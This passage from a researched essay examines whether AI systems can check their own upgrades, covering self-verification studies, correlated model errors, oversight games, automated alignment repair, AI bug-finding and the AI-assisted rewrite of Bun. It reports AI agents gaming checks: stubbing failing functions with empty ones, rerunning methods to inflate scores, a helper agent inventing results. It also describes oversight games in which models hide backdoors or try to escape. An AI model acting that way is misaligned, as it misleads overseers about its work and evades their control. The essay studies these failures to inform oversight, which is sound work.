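Now suppose an upgraded planner gets 90 plans out of 100 right but reviews them no better than before:

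| Planner | Sound plans | Sound plans among those it accepts | Gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 60% | 82% | 22 points | 55% |
| New | 90% | 96% | 6 points | 64% |

The gap shrinks because there is less left to improve. Song and colleagues therefore also use a relative gap, which divides the gap by the largest improvement possible. But the relative gap rises in this example even though the planner accepts the same share of faulty plans. To find out whether judgement has improved, researchers also need to know how often a model accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones.

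### The first measurements

Song and colleagues tested models with half a billion to 72 billion weights on two sets of mathematics problems, and had each model answer every question 128 times. The smallest models gained nothing from judging their own answers. When larger models explained their judgement before giving a score, the relative gap rose steadily with the amount of computation used to train them, but the absolute gap did not.

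Part of that rise could come from better answers, as in the example. But the gap also grew when the researchers kept the answering model fixed and used larger models as reviewers, so larger models did judge better.

The researchers then repeated the cycle, training each model on the answers it had accepted. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models of 7 to 72 billion weights. The models' answers also became less varied, possibly because the models rejected rare but correct ones. A system that learned only from its own judgement would therefore soon stop improving.

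Models also had trouble with self-correction, which means revising a single answer. According to *AhaPro* (2026), Jie Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that models corrected themselves unreliably without outside feedback and sometimes replaced right answers with wrong ones. *AhaPro* adds that models do better when someone tells them where the error is, which suggests that finding the error is a large part of the difficulty.

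### Newer models

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) cite several sceptical papers on self-improvement, including one by Stechly and colleagues. They tested 37 models, including newer ones trained to reason at length before answering. Models gained least from reviewing their own answers, and more accurate models did not gain more from doing so. More accurate models were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from models in other families (series of related models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3).

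The older models in the new tests did gain from self-review, so the results may not contradict those of Song and colleagues. Lu and colleagues suggest that newer models gain little because they already check their work while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96 per cent of Qwen3's answers, but in only 1 to 2 per cent of those from the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5. A small gap may therefore mean that a model has already checked its work rather than that it judges poorly. Either way, a second review by the same model removes few of the remaining faults, which limits its use as a gate.

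Models may also fail to use knowledge they have. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compares how models handle errors in their own output with how they handle errors from outside. Its "blind spot" rate, which measures errors that models could catch elsewhere but missed in their own output, averaged 64.5 per cent and was 41.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4, one of the stronger models. Inserting a word such as "But" after an error led models to correct more errors, so they had at least some ability that they were not using.

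A system could also use its confidence to decide which answers need more checking, but only if it is less confident when it is wrong. A model that solves 80 per cent of its tasks and always reports 80 per cent confidence is right about its average success rate, but its confidence doesn't show which tasks it failed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures how well agents' confidence separates the tasks they solved from those they failed. Recent models sometimes did better on this measure than earlier ones and sometimes worse, and reliability in general improved more slowly than accuracy.

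### Harder errors

A reviewer can improve and still catch a smaller share of errors if the errors become harder to find. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Variation in Verification*, using 14 open models and GPT-4o to both write and review answers. When stronger models wrote the answers, reviewers rejected a much smaller share of the wrong ones and accepted only a slightly larger share of the right ones.

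Models that solved more problems were generally better reviewers too, but this depended on the difficulty of the problems. On problems of medium difficulty, reviewing improved along with solving ability. On easy problems, greater solving ability made little difference to reviewing, and on hard ones it helped only above a certain level. In some cases, GPT-4o was no more useful as a reviewer than a model with 7 billion parameters.

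An upgrade that improves both solving and reviewing therefore has two opposite effects on self-verification. These experiments do not give a general rate for either effect, so they cannot determine the yardstick's exponent k.

### Which tasks are easy to check

Some tasks offer much more to gain from self-review than others. Song and colleagues compared trivia questions with small sudoku puzzles, using Qwen-2 models of different sizes:

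| Weights | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.0 points | 0.6% | 0.0 points |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 points | 2.1% | −0.1 points |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 points | 8.8% | 17.0 points |

A short program can check a finished sudoku, and in theory checking one is far easier than solving it. But only the largest model tested could use this advantage. Its accuracy rose from about 9 to 26 per cent when it filtered its own answers. Trivia answers involve no calculation to check, so a model that lacks the relevant fact has little basis for judging its guess.

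Models can sometimes recognise a fact they cannot recall. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained models on invented facts and found that the models could confirm an answer before they could produce it. They then asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models about share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For the least documented facts, the models could neither produce nor recognise the answer. With more coverage they could recognise it, and with still more they could also produce it.

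These results don't necessarily conflict with the trivia results. Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong answers that the models had to reject. When a model reviews its own guess, any wrong answer is one it already found plausible.

Davidson and colleagues also found that models trained on a changed fact gave the new answer when asked, but accepted both the old and the new one when reviewing answers. This could be a problem for a system that keeps learning. For example, a planner trained on the news that a bridge had closed might stop proposing routes across it, yet still approve an old plan that used it.

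Mathematical proofs in ordinary language are harder to check than sudoku puzzles because somebody has to judge every step. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models' grades with experts' grades on solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Even the best models had considerable room for improvement. A new grading method reduced the error by 14 per cent relative to an earlier one but did not remove the need for expert judgement. Writing a proof in Lean would let a computer check each step, but only for claims that somebody can state formally.

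### Shared errors

Suppose an author and a reviewer each miss 20 per cent of faults. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only 4 per cent (0.2 × 0.2). If the reviewer is the same model and misses exactly the same faults, 20 per cent slip through and the review is useless. Most real pairs probably fall somewhere between these extremes:

| Faults each one misses | Share of the author's missed faults that the reviewer also misses | Faults that slip through |
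|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 4% |
| 20% | 60% | 12% |
| 20% | 100% | 20% |
| 10% | 60% | 6% |

The last row shows that better models can catch fewer faults together. Each model misses half as many faults as either model in the first row's independent pair, but more faults get past both because their mistakes overlap.

Two papers suggest that models' mistakes overlap more as the models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. This happened substantially more often when both models were accurate, or when they shared a developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses a different measure, which adjusts for the agreement expected from accuracy alone, and also finds that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

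Harder questions do not seem to explain the trend, since similarity rose only slightly with difficulty. But some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and better models may give the closer ones more often. Two models could then agree on a wrong answer without sharing a blind spot. The papers also measure answers to questions, not judgements about upgrades, so they don't give a share for the table's middle column.

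Using a different model as the reviewer still helps. Lu and colleagues found that review worked better the less alike the two models' answers were, and Ebner's second model found two false assumptions that SafeJIT's author had missed. But if the best models keep growing more alike, a system will have fewer independent reviewers to choose from.

### Overseeing a stronger model

An older version of a model is usually weaker than the successor it reviews. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how much this matters by having models compete in four games. One side tried to deceive or escape, and the other, the overseer, tried to stop it.

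They measured general ability with a rating system like the one used in chess. A lead of 400 points means that people would be expected to prefer the stronger model's answers about ten times out of eleven. With a gap of that size, they estimated these success rates:

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two arguing models is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
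| Backdoor Code | Find a fault hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate is barely above the 50% expected from guessing. The estimates already allow for intermediate steps, in which each trusted model checks a slightly stronger one that then becomes the next overseer. Smaller steps are easier, but all of them have to succeed. Estimated success generally fell as the gap between the first overseer and the final model widened.

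For a self-improving system, it also matters what happens if the overseer improves too. Suppose the overseer and its opponent each gain 100 points of general ability, so the gap between them stays the same. If each point adds m<sub>G</sub> to the overseer's skill at the game and m<sub>H</sub> to its opponent's, the overseer's skill relative to its opponent's changes by 100(m<sub>G</sub> − m<sub>H</sub>). Engels and colleagues found that m<sub>G</sub> was larger in Mafia, Debate and Wargames, so oversight in those games would become easier if the trend continued.

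In Backdoor Code, which most resembles reviewing an upgrade, m<sub>H</sub> was larger. Stronger models succeeded more often because more of their backdoors worked, not because they hid them better. This advantage could run out once nearly every backdoor works. The programs were short and the researchers had told the models to deceive, so the results are only a rough guide to reviewing a real successor.

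### Repairing models with outside scores

A system relies less on its own judgement when something outside it scores its work. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a project in Anthropic's fellowship programme that used this approach. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, such as deception, flattery and obeying disguised harmful requests.

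Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, and another copy of Claude checked its code for forbidden shortcuts. The agent then trained the model, and a separate program scored it. The score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved, so raising a benchmark from 40 to 70 per cent counted as half. The researchers combined several benchmarks so that the total was zero if any one of them did not improve.

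The agents found methods that improved all ten behaviours. The improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. According to Anthropic, the agents achieved 85 per cent of the possible improvement on deception, while human researchers achieved 20 per cent. But the humans had up to eight hours and could not test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

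In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, before it had received most of its usual safety training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 per cent on a test of its behaviour, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. This is some evidence that a model can help repair a stronger successor.

The agents still depended on measurements that people had chosen and checked. When they optimised a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. The check for lost abilities could miss a drop of about 11 points. The repaired models followed instructions less well in all ten cases. Another Claude model wrote and graded the test conversations for the repaired small models, so the tests could have missed problems that Claude models generally fail to notice.

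The researchers flagged 39 of the 1,601 proposed methods as cheating. Most of these were repeat runs of the same method, made in the hope of getting a better score by chance. Chen and colleagues warn that a model trying harder to evade detection could tamper with the scoring, and that new kinds of failure have no benchmark. They also expect repairs to fall behind if dangerous behaviour appears only during tasks that last days, because each test would then take much longer.

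### Research without an outside score

A benchmark isn't enough to judge whether a research paper is good. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. These agents also ran Claude Opus 4.8, and each had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing power for experiments. The papers' original authors then reviewed the results.

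The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but the authors rejected both papers. One agent tried a few ways to detect a change in data, failed, and concluded that no such method could work. A second run on that question with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems.

The agents did catch some of their own errors. In five cases a helper agent invented or misreported a result, and the main agent, which was told to check the helpers' work, found the problem each time. When one experiment seemed to overturn a paper's main finding, the agent checked the statistics and found a mistake.

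They also had a separate copy of the model review each draft, and it never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. For example, it and a human reviewer both objected that the personality traits in one paper looked hand-picked. But it was milder than the experts, usually giving a "weak reject", and it listed the most serious faults alongside minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, although they needed to start again with a better approach. They also gave too much weight to an outside AI reviewer that had given their early drafts favorable reviews.

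Kirgis and colleagues think this shows that models can review research better than they can do it, which would give a self-improving system something to learn from. But they acknowledge that they can't tell how accurate the reviewer was, because both papers were bad. A reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. A test of whether it can recognise good research would have to include papers that experts had accepted as well as ones they had rejected.

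## AI bug-finding and the growth of AI-written code

Code is easier to review than research in one respect, because a bug report usually includes an input that triggers the bug, and anyone can run the program on that input to confirm it. In 2026 AI models found thousands of bugs in widely used software. They also wrote much of the new code that needed review.

The number of bugs found doesn't show whether review keeps pace with the code. Suppose the planner's code contains 1,000 bugs and a reviewer finds 400. After an upgrade, the code contains 5,000 bugs and a better reviewer finds 1,000. The reviewer finds more bugs than before, but the share found has fallen from 40 to 20 per cent, and 4,000 bugs remain instead of 600. To tell whether review keeps pace, researchers would have to measure the share of bugs that a reviewer finds as programs get larger and their parts depend more on one another.

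### Estimating the share with planted bugs

Nobody knows how many faults a real program contains, but testers can estimate the number by planting some and seeing how many the reviewer finds. Suppose they plant 100 faults in the planner, and the reviewer finds 60 of them along with 30 real ones. If the two kinds are equally hard to find, those 30 are about 60 per cent of the real faults, so the program had about 50 and about 20 remain.

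With 100 planted faults, chance alone could move the estimate of the reviewer's detection rate by about 10 percentage points either way. A bigger risk is that the planted faults are easier to find than the real ones. If the reviewer finds 60 per cent of the planted faults and 30 real ones, the estimate is that 20 real faults remain. If those 30 are only 20 per cent of the real faults, the program had 150 and 120 remain.

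Testers could measure how the share of faults a reviewer finds changes with program size by planting the same kinds of fault in programs of 10,000, 100,000 and a million lines. They would also have to vary how much of the program a reviewer must understand to see each fault. A reviewer that reads one function at a time might find the same share of simple mistakes in a program of any size, but it would miss faults like the one in xv6's console buffer, where two pieces of code that worked separately failed when combined.

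Testers can also use old bugs instead of planted ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that an automated Claude review of every code change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Anthropic's engineers had missed these bugs, so they may be harder to find than most. But the figure means little without a count of false alarms. It is also a single average, so it doesn't show whether the reviewer did worse on large changes.

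Even a constant share would let more faults through as the system grew. Suppose each upgrade introduces three times as many new faults as the one before, and the gate may let through only 300 each time:

| Upgrade | New faults | Share the reviewer may miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 30% |
| 2 | 3,000 | 10% |
| 3 | 9,000 | 3.3% |
| 4 | 27,000 | 1.1% |

Repairs can also add faults. If the reviewer finds 700 of the first 1,000 faults and one repair in ten creates a new fault, 370 remain instead of 300.

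### Vulnerabilities in old code

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, which are faults that attackers can exploit. They included some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published on 22 May, gives figures for the model's search of more than 1,000 open-source projects:

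| Stage | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Reported by the model, all severities | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people, out of those 6,202 | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and as high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical, passed on to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched, out of those 530 | 75 |

Six independent security firms did most of the checking. They and Anthropic confirmed 90.6 per cent of the reports they examined, but only 62.4 per cent were both real and as serious as the model had estimated.

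The 90.6 per cent is the share of the model's reports that were correct. It doesn't measure how many of the existing bugs the model found, so a model that reported one obvious bug and missed a thousand others would score 100 per cent. Anthropic doesn't estimate how many vulnerabilities remain in these projects.

Software maintainers had mixed experiences. Mozilla writes in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) that only months earlier, AI-generated bug reports had mostly been "unwanted slop". They took almost no effort to produce, but maintainers needed a lot of time to find out they were wrong. Mozilla says the bugs then suddenly became "very good". According to TechRepublic's *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026), Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, concluded that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively".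 Anthropic reports that Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems and judged the false-alarm rate better than that of human testers.

Other maintainers could not keep up, and some asked Anthropic to report bugs more slowly so they had time to design patches. Serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average. The count of 75 patches is low partly because maintainers usually have 90 days before a bug becomes public, and Anthropic may have missed some patches that nobody announced. But Anthropic says that confirming, reporting and fixing bugs now limits progress more than finding them does.

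AI can also write the patches. Companies used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, mostly in code they controlled. Anthropic doesn't report how many of these patches introduced new faults, so the number doesn't show how much safer the software became.

Mozilla's work on Firefox allows a rough estimate of the share of vulnerabilities that one AI model finds. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, so the older model had found no more than about 27. If the 271 were already in the code when Opus 4.6 searched it, and both models searched all of it, Opus 4.6 found at most 9 per cent of the vulnerabilities now known. Mythos Preview may have had more computing time or searched more of the browser, which would make the comparison unfair to Opus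 4.6.

The same method can't yet estimate what share of the faults Mythos Preview found, because a better reviewer would first have to search the same code. In Firefox, a newer model found many faults that earlier reviewers had missed, which supports the optimists' claim that reviewers improve. But both searches covered much the same program, whereas a better reviewer in a self-improving system would have to search a larger and less familiar one.

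### More code and less human review

The amount of new code is growing quickly. A study in *Science*, cited by Fortune (2026) in January, estimated that AI wrote about 29 per cent of Python functions in American projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic cautions that line counts exaggerate the gain in productivity, but somebody still has to check the extra code.

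Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it. Claude now automatically reviews every proposed change to the company's code before it can be merged.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed one software company through this change. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer completed per month. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

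By April 2026, active developers were each submitting 44.3 pull requests a month on average, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. The company had also grown, so the total rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing rose only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Combining these percentages with the growth in volume gives a rough picture of what happened for every 100 pull requests in early 2025:

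| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 145 |
| No human review | 11 | 100 |
| An AI reviewed, with or without a person | 19 | 260 |

People therefore commented on more pull requests than before, but the number they never looked at grew about ninefold. The median length of a pull request also rose from 35 to 61 lines.

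The share of the company's pull requests that undid an earlier change, called reverts, stayed flat or fell slightly. This could mean that AI reviewers caught enough faults to make up for the missing human review. But engineers revert a change only after somebody notices a problem, and a subtle fault may stay hidden for years. He and colleagues acknowledge that reverts do not measure defects, incidents or maintainability. They conclude only that quality did not suddenly drop, and note that researchers have barely begun to evaluate automated reviewers.

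They also looked for signs that AI-written changes needed repairs. They estimated that bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold with AI use, while pull requests overall rose 1.8-fold. Without the company's bug records, they couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old bugs or ones AI had introduced. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same project. This is only weak evidence against widespread faults in AI-written changes, because the researchers couldn't check whether a fix touched the same files as the earlier change.

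The developers chose when and how much to use AI, so other changes at the company may explain part of the increase in output. The company also had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, which made large gains more likely there than elsewhere.

Evidence from other organisations is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations with AI projects. People reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the median review rate for those with signs of AI use was 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests made by people working with AI closed without explicit review.

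People may take longer to review AI-written code than human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations that found reviewers went through 11.8 per cent more rounds for AI-generated code. He et al. found no difference in the number of rounds at their company, but AI-written pull requests took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to approval.

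### Whether AI writes more complicated code

Checking could also take more work because AI writes code that is harder to follow. To study this, He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, to 1,380 similar projects that had not.

The adopters wrote much more code at first, but the increase disappeared after two months. Warnings from static analysis, which scans code for suspicious patterns without running it, rose by 30 per cent and a measure of the code's complexity rose by about 42 per cent, and both of these increases lasted.

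Larger programs produce more warnings and score higher on complexity. After He, Miller and colleagues allowed for size and other differences between projects, Cursor had no clear effect on warnings, but complexity was still 9 per cent higher. By this estimate, AI both increased the amount of code and made code of a given size somewhat harder to follow. The researchers also found that projects grew more slowly after their warnings and complexity increased.

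Most of the projects adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025, so the results come from much weaker models than those of 2026. Many of Anthropic's staff thought that Claude's code was still worse than human code in late 2025 but about equally good by mid-2026. These are opinions about the code they worked with and don't measure its complexity. A complexity score may also be a poor guide to what an AI reviewer finds difficult, since a model can consider more code at once than a person can.

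### The port of Bun

In May 2026, AI agents took 11 days to rewrite Bun in another programming language. Bun is a large program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the project. Jarred Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory themselves. Many of its bugs came from using memory after releasing it, releasing it twice or forgetting to release it. Rust's compiler rejects most code with the first two faults, and Rust releases most memory automatically. To rewrite Bun in Rust, Sumner used up to 64 copies of an early version of Claude Fable 5 at a time, at a cost of about $165,000. He estimates the work would have taken three engineers a year.

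The checking had four parts:

1. Two other copies of Claude reviewed each change. They saw the change but not the author's reasoning, and their instructions were to assume that the code was wrong.
2. The Rust compiler found about 16,000 errors in the first full translation, which the agents then fixed.
3. The agents had to make Bun's existing tests pass on six combinations of operating system and processor. On one of them, the suite had 60,624 tests containing about 1.4 million individual checks.
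4. Sumner read much of the code beside the original and checked that the AI reviewers were catching real differences.

Each part caught faults that another could miss. In one case, the new code gave memory to a library that would release it later, but Rust released the memory as soon as that section of code ended. The library would then have used the released memory and released it again. The code compiled without an error, but an AI reviewer found the fault by reading it.

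The agents also took shortcuts. When Sumner told them to get the program to compile, some put empty functions in place of ones that had errors. An empty function compiles, but it fails any test that depends on what the function does. Sumner changed the reviewers' instructions so that they rejected such workarounds.

The test suite was valuable because it existed before the agents began, so they could not make their work easier by writing weaker tests. Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted any. Bun's developers had written the suite in TypeScript, and it checks Bun's external behaviour, so the same tests worked for both versions. The port was also meant to preserve Bun's behaviour, so the old version served as the specification.

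The tests still missed some faults. By July, users and developers had found 19 things that used to work and no longer did, and the team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, one assertion in Bun, a check that stops the program if a condition is false, also added a file to a list needed for updating web pages during development. The Zig version always ran that step, but the Rust version used a kind of assertion that the compiler removes from released programs, so the file was missing from the list in released versions but not in the ones developers use for debugging.

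Another fault appeared only in large projects, so a small test project would not reveal it. An agent had left a temporary number in the code, which reduced the number of filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects reached the lower limit.

After the port, the team did 11 rounds of AI security review and ran Bun's parsers, the parts that read code and data files, on generated inputs 100 billion times. Those runs led to about 15 further fixes. Millions of people may also have unknowingly tested the new version, because Claude Code began using it in June. Willison (2026) confirmed that Claude Code uses it by finding the names of 563 Rust source files in his copy.

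Nineteen known faults in more than half a million lines is a good result, but nobody knows how many more remain undiscovered. Sumner also doesn't report how many faults the AI reviewers caught in total, so his account gives no estimate of what share of the faults they caught.

A better planner would be harder to check than the port, because the old planner's tests would not cover its new abilities.

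### Making code easier to check

The port also shows how AI can reduce the work of later reviews. Reviewers of the Zig code had to work out where the program released each piece of memory. In most of the Rust code, the compiler now does this for every change. It checks each function against short descriptions of the functions that function calls, so its work grows roughly in proportion to the amount of code, and the yardstick's exponent k is close to 1 for memory-release faults.

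This made some improvements easier to approve. The old version of Bun leaked about 3 megabytes of memory each time it prepared a project for release within the same process. After 2,000 repetitions, it used 6,745 megabytes, compared with 609 for the new version. The team had tried to fix such leaks in Zig but did not merge the work, partly because they found it hard to be sure it was correct.

The compiler's guarantee has limits. About 4 per cent of the Rust code is in sections marked "unsafe", where programmers can do things that the compiler doesn't fully check. Many of these sections connect Bun to libraries written in C and C++. The compiler also doesn't check whether code does what people want. It accepted all 19 faults that turned up after the port.

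AI could also simplify code without changing its language, for example by removing duplicate functions or separating parts that depend on one another. He, Miller and colleagues recommend that coding tools point out needless complexity and suggest ways to reduce it. They think models may write complicated code because training rewards passing tests more than writing readable code. A gate could counter this by rejecting upgrades that raise a complexity score too much. But an agent might lower the score by splitting a long function into many small pieces that are just as hard to understand together.

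A better test of simplification would be to plant equivalent bugs in the old and new versions of a program and compare the shares that the same reviewer finds. For Bun, these would have to include logic errors as well as memory errors, because the Rust compiler would catch many of the memory errors before any reviewer saw them. Sumner reports no such comparison, so his account shows that the compiler took over part of the checking but not that the rest became easier to review.
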